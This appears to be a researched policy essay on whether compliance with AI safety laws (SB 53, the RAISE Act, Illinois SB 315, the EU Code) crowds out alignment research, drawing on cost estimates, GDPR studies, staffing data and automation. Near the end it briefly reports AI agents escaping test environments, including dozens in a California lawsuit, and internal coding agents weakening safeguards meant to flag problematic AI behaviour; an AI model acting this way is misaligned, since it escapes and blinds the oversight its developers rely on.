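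The Future Society interviewed experts at AI companies and testing organisations and used cost data from car approval and medical devices. Its estimate assumes that a five-person team works for three months on a model trained with 10^24 operations, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. A model trained with 10^26 operations would therefore need 2.2 staff-years, including 0.9 from the team's two specialists. The total cost would be about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of an investment of nearly €2 billion. At 10^24 operations, the share would be 1.34 percent.

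These percentages look too low because The Future Society's investment figure includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can use for several models. The Future Society also favoured stricter rules, which may have biased its estimate downward, though it assumed San Francisco salaries and added the new staff to existing teams, both of which raise the cost. It called the result an upper bound because the Parliament's draft was the most demanding one under discussion in 2023. The estimate may no longer be an upper bound, because the Code published two years later covers evaluation, security and incident reporting in much more detail.

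The Code contains no cost estimate. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it says only that the work "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but for a "high-risk" AI system, a separate category with different duties.

The highest figures come from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, at $5 million and $15 million, and guessed that a large company would spend $25 million to replicate their work. That is about a thousandth of $25 billion, the low end of Alexander's range for training the then-future GPT-6. People working at AI companies told Alexander that the real cost would be ten times higher, around 1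 percent of training costs, mostly because of complexity, personnel and delay. Mandatory audits and chips that reveal their location might add another 1 percent.

Alexander and the Future Society both compare compliance costs with the cost of building a model, because they want to know whether regulation slows AI development. For judging whether compliance crowds out safety research, the safety budget is the better comparison. If safety receives 5 percent of total spending, a compliance cost of 0.07 percent of the total equals 1.4 percent of the safety budget, but a cost of 1 percent equals a fifth of it. Losing a fifth would be serious, but the safety team probably wouldn't bear the whole cost, because delay falls mainly on the product side.

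The estimates range from one employee to about 50, assuming each of Alexander's testers costs half a million dollars a year. Alexander's figure covers all the testing, much of which companies already do, so the added work is smaller. For the American state laws, a few staff-years per company seems more likely than dozens, at least until the Illinois audits begin in 2028. The European Code probably adds more work because it requires new evaluations for most models.

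### How a duty could enlarge the budget

A legislature could set the safety budget directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that the government could require companies to spend set percentages of their compute on customers and on safety research, preferably transparent research, leaving the rest for capability work. No current regime does this. The Code requires adequate resources for evaluation without specifying a share, and Gan notes that the White House accord sets aside no compute for safety.

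A floor of this kind would work only if it exceeded what the company already spends and an auditor could tell safety research from capability research. The second condition is harder to meet because some legitimate safety research also makes models more capable, and a developer short of safety hours would have a strong incentive to relabel borderline projects as safety work. Anthropic does not seem to have the records an audit would need, since its 6 percent figure is based on a single week of best-effort labels.

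A legal duty also gives the safety team influence when a launch depends on its work. For example, SB 53 requires companies to publish a transparency report no later than the model's launch, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. If the evaluation team is too small to finish the report on time, the company has to postpone the launch or break the law. Hiring a few more evaluators costs much less than delaying a flagship product by a week, so the safety team's request for staff becomes easy to approve.

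This argument is persuasive, but the company needs only enough people to avoid delay, so it may hire only report writers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature also streamlined what the reports must contain and dropped testing disclosures that an earlier bill had required, so the company can publish a thinner report. The Code has more potential to expand research, since evaluators need skill and time with the model before its release.

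Rules that bind rivals equally could also let a company spend more on safety. A developer that devotes months to safety while its competitors ship risks losing customers to them, and a common rule reduces that disadvantage. But the American laws mostly require each developer to publish its own framework and follow it. A rival can write a weaker framework and spend less, so these laws equalise disclosure more than spending. A required minimum of safety compute would come much closer to equal treatment, as long as it covered every serious competitor.

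There are quite strong economic reasons to expect companies to do too little safety research without legal duties. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists several: the research has high upfront costs, much of its benefit goes to other companies, and competition for market share draws investment elsewhere. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the article argues for mandatory insurance, but the point about benefits to other companies is standard economics.

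Suppose a new method for monitoring models costs $10 million to develop and is worth $6 million to each of five developers. It would be worth $30 million to them together, but none will pay for it alone. A law that requires all five to have such a method would get it developed. This would be wasteful if each developed its own, for $50 million in total, but sharing the work would cost them $2 million each. A law that only makes companies publish their results might worsen the underinvestment, because rivals could copy the method for free. To fix the underinvestment, a law must impose a duty that companies can meet only by doing or funding research, and most American duties are not of that kind.

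### How large are the penalties?

These mechanisms all work better if breaking the law is expensive. SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. New York's legislature also lowered its penalties, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes. The version Rinehart analysed set fines at 5 to 15 percent of compute costs, while Governor Hochul's office put those in the amended Act at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

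The maximum fine in Illinois is $3 million. The state's audit and framework duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so one fine is at most 0.6 percent of a covered firm's annual revenue. The table compares one maximum fine with the revenue of a company just over the threshold and of one with $20 billion.

| Regime | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
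|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| Illinois SB 315 | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% or more | 3% |

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill came to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $61 million a day. The largest Illinois fine would cover a little over an hour of that spending. California's $1 million fine is roughly two years' pay for one research scientist in the Future Society's costing. The fines alone would give a company no reason to hire ten more evaluators, although several violations could add up. If the state laws enlarge safety budgets, it will mostly be because companies dislike breaking the law in public or want to avoid delaying a launch.

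The European rules give a safety team a stronger financial argument for a larger budget. A 3 percent fine on $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, hundreds of times what the Future Society expected compliance to cost for one model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand access to models and order recalls, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). During a recall, a developer would lose the model's European revenue. The Commission is unlikely to order a recall over a late report, but it might over a missing evaluation, and a company can avoid that risk by paying for more evaluators.

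## What data protection law did to company investment and innovation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is an earlier example of regulation with large fines and extensive paperwork. Since May 2018, it has applied to companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU. A company needs a legal basis for each use of the data, such as the person's consent. It must state its purpose in advance, collect no more data than that purpose requires, and in most cases correct, delete or hand over the data when the person asks. It must also assess risky uses beforehand, report breaches, and keep records showing that it complied. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, compared with 3 percent of turnover for developers of general-purpose AI models.

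The regulation is a test of the claim that compliance work comes out of a fixed budget. It gave lawyers, engineers and researchers new work at thousands of firms on the same date, and many of those firms had reported their research spending and profits for years. If their budgets were fixed, research should have fallen at the firms with the most new compliance work.

But the GDPR also restricts data that many researchers need, so research could have fallen after 2018 even if compliance had taken no time. An AI safety law takes up safety researchers' time but leaves them free to study the same models as before. Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review published in February 2026, know of no research that systematically links the burden of compliance to innovation. Most of the studies measure the effects of lost data and compliance work together.

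Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects, and their working title was "Much Ado about Little?". After reading the evidence, they changed "little" to "quite a lot". Germany's federal research ministry partly funded their work. Amazon, which must itself comply with the regulation, paid for the other recent review, Decarolis and Firullo (2025), *Unlocking growth*, published with the law firm Clifford Chance. Both reviews conclude that the regulation has held back innovation in Europe, but Martin and von Grafenstein are much more critical of the individual studies.

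### Research spending and profits

The largest estimated fall in research spending was at drug companies. Koski (2025), *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, a working paper from the Finnish institute ETLA funded by the government agency Business Finland, followed 390 pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms from 2013 to 2023. About half had their headquarters in the EU and its close neighbours, the UK, Japan or South Korea, which all adopted strict privacy laws. The rest, nine-tenths of them American, were based in countries that did not. Koski matched the two groups on staff, sales and profits in 2015, then compared how their research spending changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Four years after a law took effect, research spending at the regulated firms was an estimated 39 percent lower than it would have been without the law, with a range of roughly 20 to 53 percent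 based on the standard error.

The timing of the fall in research spending is hard to explain by paperwork alone. Companies do most of the work of rewriting policies and rebuilding systems around the law's start date, yet Koski found no significant change in spending that year or in the next two. The fall appeared in the third year after the start date, at about 24 percent, and grew in the fourth (2021 and 2022 for European firms). Koski suggests that the Schrems II ruling of July 2020 made matters worse. In it, the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The ruling added paperwork, because companies then had to assess the legal position of each recipient country, but it also delayed or stopped some joint studies.

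The pandemic is another possible cause. It changed drug companies' research spending in 2021 and 2022, and there is no reason to think it did so equally on both sides of the Atlantic. Koski found no fall in research in four industries that use little personal data, including food and cars. A general European slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a shock specific to drug research remains possible.

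Technology companies seem to have paid for compliance out of profits. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, with funding from the bank Citi, used the accounts of 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU, from 2011 to 2020. Foreign firms that serve European consumers must also follow the GDPR, so a simple comparison of European and American firms would understate its effect. Frey and Presidente instead compared firms in industries that sell a lot to EU consumers with firms in industries that sell them little. Among the highly exposed information and communications firms, profits fell by 2.1 percent and sales did not change. One-off expenses rose by about a fifth and the wage bill by about a tenth. (Decarolis and Firullo attribute to this paper an 8 percent fall in profits and a 2 percent fall in sales, but the published version has the figures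 given here.)

Research spending did not fall in that sample. It was flat at firms that sold more to European consumers and rose by about 7 percent at firms that relied more on European technology suppliers, perhaps because they were building their own replacements for services that had become more expensive. Only a minority of the firms report research spending, and Frey and Presidente do not firmly claim that the effects are causal. Still, if budgets had been fixed, research spending would have fallen as the wage bill grew. The accounts do not show how researchers spent their time, though. A company may well record an engineer's salary as research spending in a month when the engineer only traced where customer data went.

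The difference between the drug firms and the technology firms is probably due in part to data. A clinical trial needs patients' health records, but a software company can often redesign its product to use less personal data. *Uncertainty and Investments in Data and R&D* (Mohades and Savona, 2025) uses a Bank of Italy survey of more than 11,000 firms and finds that investment in data leads firms to spend more on research. If so, a law that makes data harder to use could reduce research even if compliance takes none of engineers' time. The paper's method treats the GDPR as an outside shock that affects research only through investment in data, so it cannot measure how much compliance work directly displaces research, which is the effect that matters for AI safety.

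Evidence on how long the costs last is mixed. Frey and Presidente found that the fall in profits began in 2017, as firms prepared, and was no longer statistically significant from 2019. But their sample is half its usual size in 2019 and almost disappears in 2020. Decarolis and Firullo put small and medium-sized companies' yearly costs at 20 to 30 percent of their initial spending. They also show that surveyed organisations' privacy budgets rose by about 75 percent between 2019 and 2021, although the typical budget had dropped sharply in 2019 after a spike around the start date. In German surveys that Martin and von Grafenstein cite, nearly 80 percent of companies had still not fully implemented the regulation after six years, and only 12 percent expected the burden to shrink. If the costs of AI laws also persist, safety teams will need permanent posts to cover compliance.

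### New products, cloud computing and venture capital

A change in the purpose of research may also not show up in total research spending. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) studied 6,190 German firms from 2011 to 2020. In a 2019 survey, managers reported whether data protection rules had helped or hindered their firms' innovation. The study treated the firms that reported either effect, just over a third, as the affected group and weighted the others to resemble them in size, age, industry and innovation activity.

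Overall sales of new products did not change significantly. Among affected firms, the share of sales from products that were new to the firm but already on the market rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from products new to the market fell by 0.9 points, a large change because these made up only about 2 percent of the firms' sales after 2018. Blind and colleagues think the law forced firms to reorganise their data, which gave them ideas for improving existing products but used up the capacity to develop entirely new ones.

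Martin and von Grafenstein offer a less favorable interpretation, that firms may simply have altered existing products to comply with the law. The survey counts a large enough alteration as an innovation even if no customer wanted it, which would explain why the firms that complained about the law also reported more incremental innovation. Letting managers decide which firms were affected is another weakness, because a manager whose new product had failed might be more likely to blame the law. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2018, which is somewhat reassuring.

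A similar shift inside an AI company would be hard to see from outside. Its safety team could publish as many papers as before while working less on developing new methods and more on small improvements to tests that regulators already accept. Headcount and spending figures would show no crowding out.

Firms give much gloomier answers when surveys ask them directly. In *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms*, from ZEW, the German research institute that runs the innovation survey, 35 percent of firms said that the regulation had made innovation harder and 5 percent that it had made it easier. Martin and von Grafenstein note that in surveys since 2020 by BitKom, the German digital industry's trade association, between 56 and 100 percent of responding companies said that in the past year the GDPR had caused innovation projects to fail or stopped them from starting,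 up from 14 percent in 2019. Such a jump within a year is hard to attribute to the law alone, though Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that its effects took time to appear. The answers also do not show how valuable the lost projects were.

Smaller firms generally suffered more, as the three studies that split their samples by size found:

| Study | Outcome | Smaller firms | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|
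| Koski | Research spending after four years | 50% lower | 28% lower |
| Blind and colleagues | Share of sales from products new to the market | 1.6 points lower (under 20 staff) | No significant change (100 or more staff) |
| Frey and Presidente | Profits, with size measured by total assets | Significantly lower | No significant change |

Frontier developers are much closer to the larger firms, and even Koski's large firms showed no significant fall in research until the fourth year. But some of the "larger" firms in these samples have only a hundred employees, so none of the three studies closely matches a company such as Google.

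Studies of data use and venture capital have received more attention than their evidence justifies. Demirer and colleagues (2024) compared the European and American customers of a global cloud-computing provider. They found that by 2020 the Europeans stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing power than the Americans, relative to earlier trends, and estimated that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by 20 percent. Decarolis and Firullo call the study extremely valuable but warn that such costs are hard to estimate exactly.

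Martin and von Grafenstein dispute its estimates. The 20 percent figure assumes that the law made storage more expensive relative to computation, but the GDPR regulates both. The largest gap was among manufacturers, who stored 40 percent less, while software and service firms showed much smaller drops. One would expect the reverse from a law about personal data. European cloud use was growing quickly, but more slowly than American use. Private AI investment more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe, so an American AI boom could produce much of the gap.

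Jia, Jin and Wagman, in work begun in 2021, found that the number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by 22 to 25 percent after May 2018 relative to the United States and to earlier trends. The average deal shrank by up to 34 percent. American investors accounted for most of the change, and young firms that depend on data lost the most. Martin and von Grafenstein report these results without serious criticism but add that they still need confirming. European venture investment continued to grow until 2021, so the estimated loss is again slower growth, and the same AI boom may have drawn some American money home. The finding is weak evidence about frontier developers, which have raised enormous sums under the new laws.

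Two further studies are weaker. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around 2018 and that the number of new apps arriving halved. Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied that Google had changed its review process and purged poor apps at that time. They added that Apple's store had no similar drop and that Europe accounted for less than 18 percent of the Google store's app revenue. Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022) argued that the GDPR had driven clinical trials out of Europe. Martin and von Grafenstein objected that the study included countries that had not adopted the GDPR in its treated group, projected a single trend from seven uneven years, and did not account for the pandemic.

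Some of the most direct evidence on researchers' time is anecdotal. Glintborg and colleagues (2024), who worked in a Nordic consortium on personalised medicine for rheumatology, reported that over three years the group spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research. If accurate, this is a clear case of compliance crowding out research. But hospital researchers do not have a technology company's legal department, and much of the delay came from the rules on sharing patients' data. In Finland, Brück and colleagues (2024) found that the GDPR had not reduced research based on medical registries, but that a stricter national law of 2020 had.

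### Firms that the law helped

In the German data, about 4 percent of firms said that data protection rules had started or eased their innovation. Blind and colleagues found that among these firms, new products' share of total sales rose by 3.9 percentage points, with no significant loss of market novelties. ZEW reports that such help was most common in information and telecommunications services, at 15 percent of firms.

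An earlier study of start-ups by Martin and colleagues (2019) found that data protection law both constrained and stimulated innovation. Some start-ups dropped products or could not get the data they needed for AI. Others sold software that helped customers comply, or developed new ways of protecting data. Blind and colleagues, summarising that work, say that the stimulus was more apparent than the constraints, which often fell on socially problematic products that a privacy law ought to discourage. The sample was small and probably missed start-ups that had already closed because of the law.

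Data protection law created a new software industry. Since the mid-2010s, companies have built software that records consent, maps where personal data goes and answers people's requests to see it. Several of these companies became worth more than a billion dollars. Martin and von Grafenstein trace the industry directly to the GDPR, but note that American firms dominate it, because many American companies adopted the European standard and home markets in Europe were small and fragmented.

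Cao and Kretschmer (2025) found something similar inside large American financial companies. Five years after the GDPR took effect, those with more European business had invested more in machine learning and had more innovations that increased revenue. Good machine learning needs orderly data, and the law had forced these companies to organise theirs, a costly job that managers tend to postpone. The study covered only eleven companies, all rich and free to use the organised data under looser American rules. A frontier developer could still benefit in the same way. It might need better logs of its models' behaviour to meet an incident-reporting deadline, then find that its alignment researchers could use the same logs.

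### Research on privacy itself

Almost all of these studies measure innovation in general. In these studies, a slowdown in new advertising products would count against the GDPR, just as a slowdown in developing more capable models would count against an AI safety law. Neither result would show whether the law harmed the work it was meant to promote. Research on protecting privacy is a closer parallel to AI safety research, but there is much less evidence on how the GDPR affected it.

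Frey and Presidente come nearest to measuring whether the law displaced or expanded research. They searched patent documents for terms such as "privacy", "data consent" and "personal data", identified the technical fields these patents belonged to, and counted each firm's related patents. At firms that relied more on technology from European suppliers, privacy-related patents increased significantly after 2018, while total patents did not change. This implies that inventors shifted to privacy from other subjects, so the law seems to have expanded privacy research and mildly crowded out the rest.

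The result is fragile. Frey and Presidente's other measure of exposure, the share of sales to European consumers, gave a negative estimate too imprecise to be informative. The analysis of privacy patents had only 2,295 observations, because many firms never file such patents. A keyword search may also pick up a change in vocabulary, if inventors who had always worked on databases began to mention privacy once their customers cared about it. One of the example patents covers a program for managing people's consent to share their data, which is useful but closer to a compliance tool than to new knowledge about how to keep data private.

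In a second 2024 paper, Frey and Presidente examined AI patents up to 2021. After 2017, European companies increased their patents on methods that need little data by 1.6 percent and reduced those on methods that need a lot of data by 1.5 percent. Their total AI patents fell by 1.1 percent after 2018, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. The law may have steered inventors towards the kind of technology it favours while slightly shrinking the field. An AI law could do the same, and people concerned mainly with safety might consider that a good trade-off.

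Academic work on privacy assessments also appears to have grown with the law. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), a survey of research on the risk assessments that the GDPR sometimes requires, found that 22 of 30 primary studies cited the regulation as their main legal motivation. This shows that the law influenced what these academics studied, but not whether they did more research than they otherwise would have. The studies were also about the compliance procedure itself. The equivalent in AI would be more research on how to write safety frameworks, which might improve the frameworks but would not make a model easier to control.

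In contrast, an executive told Decarolis and Firullo in an anonymous interview that the national regulator had fined the executive's company even though it had invested in privacy-enhancing technologies and processed only data stripped of names. The company then moved engineers from innovation to compliance. The executive did not say whether those engineers had been working on privacy, and blamed the regulator's strict interpretation more than the GDPR. The executive is not a neutral source, since the company had paid a large fine, and Amazon paid for the interviews. Still, the danger is real, because a company that invests in better technical protection and then finds that the regulator only wants a particular procedure has less reason to invest in the next improvement.

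Software that documents compliance found a large market, but Martin and von Grafenstein report that more ambitious privacy technologies have had little commercial success despite considerable technical progress. These include methods for computing on encrypted data and for adding statistical noise so that nobody can pick out an individual. The exception is artificial data that imitates real records. Companies could satisfy most of the GDPR with records and consent forms, so they bought tools for producing them. A safety law that accepts documents as proof of compliance is likely to create a similar market.

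## Do compliance staff and alignment researchers come from the same pool?

Compliance work takes people away from safety research only where it requires a safety researcher's skills. Like the GDPR, the AI laws require many documents that people with no research training could produce, but they also require judgements that few lawyers could make alone. How much research a company loses therefore depends on which tasks it must give to researchers and how easily it can find more people to do them.

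### Which tasks need a researcher

Most of the compliance work under the American laws, the European Code and the White House accord falls into seven kinds of task. The judgements in the table are rough, and companies will divide the work differently.

| Task | Who can do most of it | What needs a safety researcher | Does the researcher's part count as research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | Lawyers | Explaining what a technical term covers in practice | No |
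| Framework drafting | Policy staff, lawyers | Setting capability thresholds, judging whether mitigations work | Sometimes |
| Incident reporting | Engineers, security staff, lawyers | Deciding whether a model was deceptive, finding the cause | Deciding rarely does; finding the cause often does |
| Evaluation design | Safety researchers | Nearly everything | Yes |
| Running tests | Engineers, subject experts | Checking that a result is valid | Rarely |
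| Security controls | Security engineers | Controls against the model itself | Sometimes |
| Risk reports | Policy staff, technical writers | The central argument and the experiments behind it | The experiments do; the drafting doesn't |

Legal analysis and security controls overlap least with alignment research. Both draw on large professions that existed long before frontier AI, and a company that needs another lawyer or network engineer can hire one from a bank. Running tests also overlaps less than one might expect. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that testing whether a model could help a novice to engineer a pathogen still depends heavily on manual work by experts. A biologist is better suited to that work than an alignment researcher, who is needed when a result looks wrong, for instance because the model seems to have recognised the test.

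Of the compliance tasks, evaluation design draws most on the same people as alignment research. It also takes the least away from research, because nearly all of it counts as research, though perhaps not on the subject the researcher would have chosen.

Compliance work reduces research when it needs a researcher but produces no new knowledge. Examples include deciding whether a log entry is a reportable incident, correcting a lawyer's summary, and answering an auditor's questions about last year's tests. A small change to the earlier formula measures this loss. Let C be the total compliance work in staff-years, r the share that is joint work, and s the share that only researchers can do. If the company hires enough lawyers, engineers and writers to cover everything else, but no extra researchers, it loses (s − r)C staff-years of research.

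In the earlier example, C was 40 staff-years and r was 0.3. If s is 0.5, researchers do 20 staff-years of compliance, of which 12 also count as research, and the company loses 8 staff-years of research. If s is 0.3, all of their compliance work counts as research, and the company loses none, even without hiring any researchers. Managers have some control over s. They can ask an alignment researcher to write a 40-page report, or to spend two hours correcting one that a technical writer has drafted from the team's notes.

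### How much the jobs overlap in practice

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, which covers the trial over OpenAI, reports board member Zico Kolter as saying that about 200 people work on safety at the company. He said the safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations, the preparedness team on OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks, the alignment team on training, and the model policy team on the document that sets out how models should behave. By this description, the people who handle the framework are not the people who do alignment research. But team names are an unreliable guide to who does what, since Kolter also said that other teams now do some of the research that belonged to two teams OpenAI had dissolved.

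Senior posts seem to need both compliance and research skills. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the "technical strategy and execution" of its framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). California's law now obliges OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes, so much of this job is compliance work. Someone who could do it could probably also lead a research team.

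OpenAI has since moved safety work closer to its other research. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president, and that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team and moved the team's work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. OpenAI disputes this.

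The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the trade-off fairly. Many security organisations have put analysts next to engineers and considered it an improvement, but under the old structure a named team was responsible for saying that a model had reached a critical threshold. The change would also affect whether compliance work crowds out research. An engineer who builds a safeguard probably understands its weaknesses better than a separate assessor would, but now has to find time for both building and assessing, and only the assessment has a legal deadline.

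Careers also suggest overlap. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, founded a research nonprofit and in 2024 became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the British institute. Beth Barnes, one of the three METR reviewers of Anthropic's August risk report, did alignment research at OpenAI before founding METR. Laboratories, evaluators and governments evidently compete for some of the same senior people. These three careers are weak evidence about more junior posts, where a policy graduate or a software engineer may do just as well as an alignment researcher.

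Thinknum's *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*, an undated blog post by a company that sells such data to investors, counted 451 open jobs at OpenAI, three times as many as a year earlier. It found that OpenAI paid a premium for jobs on its security and safety systems teams. A shortage of qualified people could explain the premium, but the safety systems team includes both people who run tests and people who do research, so the figures cannot show which of them are scarce.

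### Why safety staff leave

Compliance could also reduce research by driving researchers away, and this may matter more than the hours it takes. At a company with 200 safety staff, if the share who leave each year rose by 2.5 percentage points, the company would lose five more people a year. Five people do roughly as much work as the American state laws seem likely to add.

David Robinson, who had left OpenAI by October 2026, led the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to an article on a Chinese technology site, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). The new laws require these kinds of documents.

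Robinson gave other reasons for leaving. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. In a radio interview with Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

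Robinson doesn't blame paperwork in any of the published extracts, and they don't show that report-writing exhausted him. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as having "previously" led transparency work, so he may have moved to other duties before he resigned. He wanted more checks and a slower pace, which is nearly the opposite of a complaint about compliance. His views don't straightforwardly support regulation either, because he thought the problem lay deeper than any missing rule.

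Earlier departures also had other causes, and no frontier AI law applied to OpenAI in 2024. When Jan Leike left the company that year, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024.

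In October 2026 OpenAI also parted ways with three alignment and safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, objected that the company had not explained what kind of information was involved.

Most researchers who have publicly explained their resignations thought their employer gave safety too little weight, though others may well resign over paperwork without saying so publicly. If concern about safety is a common reason for leaving, a legal duty that gives the safety team more authority could keep researchers who would otherwise leave. A duty that only adds documents probably would not, and it might annoy them.

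A resignation also costs the company more than it costs the field. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and continued to work on alignment there.

### Where new people could come from

The number of people able to do safety work is not fixed, and the best evidence comes from OpenAI's own records. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises a November report in which OpenAI measured its researchers' contributions to each area in workweeks. Contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase in any area OpenAI tracked. The company linked the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety from other work, and the aftermath of a July incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's AI broke out of a test environment.

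Researchers who had been working on other things can therefore start contributing to safety within months, at least when management wants them to. Staff who transfer within a company also leave no gap in another organization's safety team, unlike researchers hired from another laboratory or a nonprofit. At even a fifth of that growth rate, a team of 200 would add about 30 people, several times what the state laws probably require.

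There are good reasons not to credit regulation with this growth. California's law was in force throughout the period, but OpenAI attributes the growth mainly to an incident and to hiring. The tally is also a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, and it doesn't separate research from compliance. Researchers probably spent some of the extra weeks dealing with the incident. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments, so researchers will probably also spend time explaining logs to lawyers.

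Compliance jobs could enlarge the pool by training newcomers. A physics graduate hired to run tests and compile the results will see many evaluations fail and learn why, and after a year or two may be designing better ones. The job also offers things a university cannot, such as access to unreleased models and colleagues who know them well. It may attract people who would never have applied for a job in alignment theory.

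This route depends on experienced staff having time to teach, and they are the people most likely to be busy with a reporting deadline. Newcomers may also stay in routine testing because the company always needs more tests run. From 2028, the Illinois audits will increase demand for experienced people, because audit firms will have to hire at least some specialists in model safety.

### Compliance work that AI could do

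AI agents might do much of the compliance work instead of people. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future agents to take over technical tasks such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and some interpretability work. They also expect agents to follow changes in the law, turn legal requirements into internal procedures, file transparency reports, train employees and correspond with regulators. Guarding a data centre would still need people, and they call their claim "fairly modest" because some duties will remain expensive.

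Automating the administrative tasks would save money on lawyers and policy staff, who were not going to do alignment research, so research would benefit only if the company spent the savings on it. Automating the technical tasks would free researchers directly. But an agent that can do interpretability work for a regulator can also do it for a research team. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a post about its plan for an automated AI researcher, that such a system could also be an automated safety researcher.

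Agents already do some of this work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the agents' abilities may not have improved by that much. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users.

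OpenAI measured research tasks, not legal ones, but some compliance work resembles research. Searching logs for possible incidents is much like watching a training run, so agents should be fairly good at it. Building a new evaluation is harder because it usually involves writing complicated code and then judging whether the result means anything. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "humans are still central to AI development".

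A success rate overstates the time saved, because someone has to find the failures. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch:

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 62% |

Companies could skip some of the checking in ordinary research, where a mistake wastes an afternoon. They will be more careful with a legally required report, because a false statement in it can break the law. O'Keefe and Frazier set a much higher standard in their example of a duty that starts only once a tool can automate it. The tool would have to determine whether the law covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent each, for no more than $10,000 per model. They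 acknowledge that such a law might take effect too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tool. The state laws have fixed start dates instead.

Automation also makes each researcher's hour more valuable, which partly offsets the time it saves. In a survey that OpenAI included in its November report, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep coding agents. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much each. If agents speed up compliance by the same factor, a risk report that used to take a researcher 30 days now takes 18, but the researcher could have done 30 days' worth of research by the old standard in that time. The company loses as much research as before, although out of a larger total. Compliance displaces less research in absolute terms only if agents speed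 up compliance more than they speed up research.

Agents may well take over monitoring and routine reports, but they also need supervision. In October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. A company that lets agents search for its incidents will need researchers to check that the agents report what they find, including when an incident involves another copy of the same model. Developing a reliable way to check this would be alignment research that other companies could use.

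## What compliance does to the attention of company leaders

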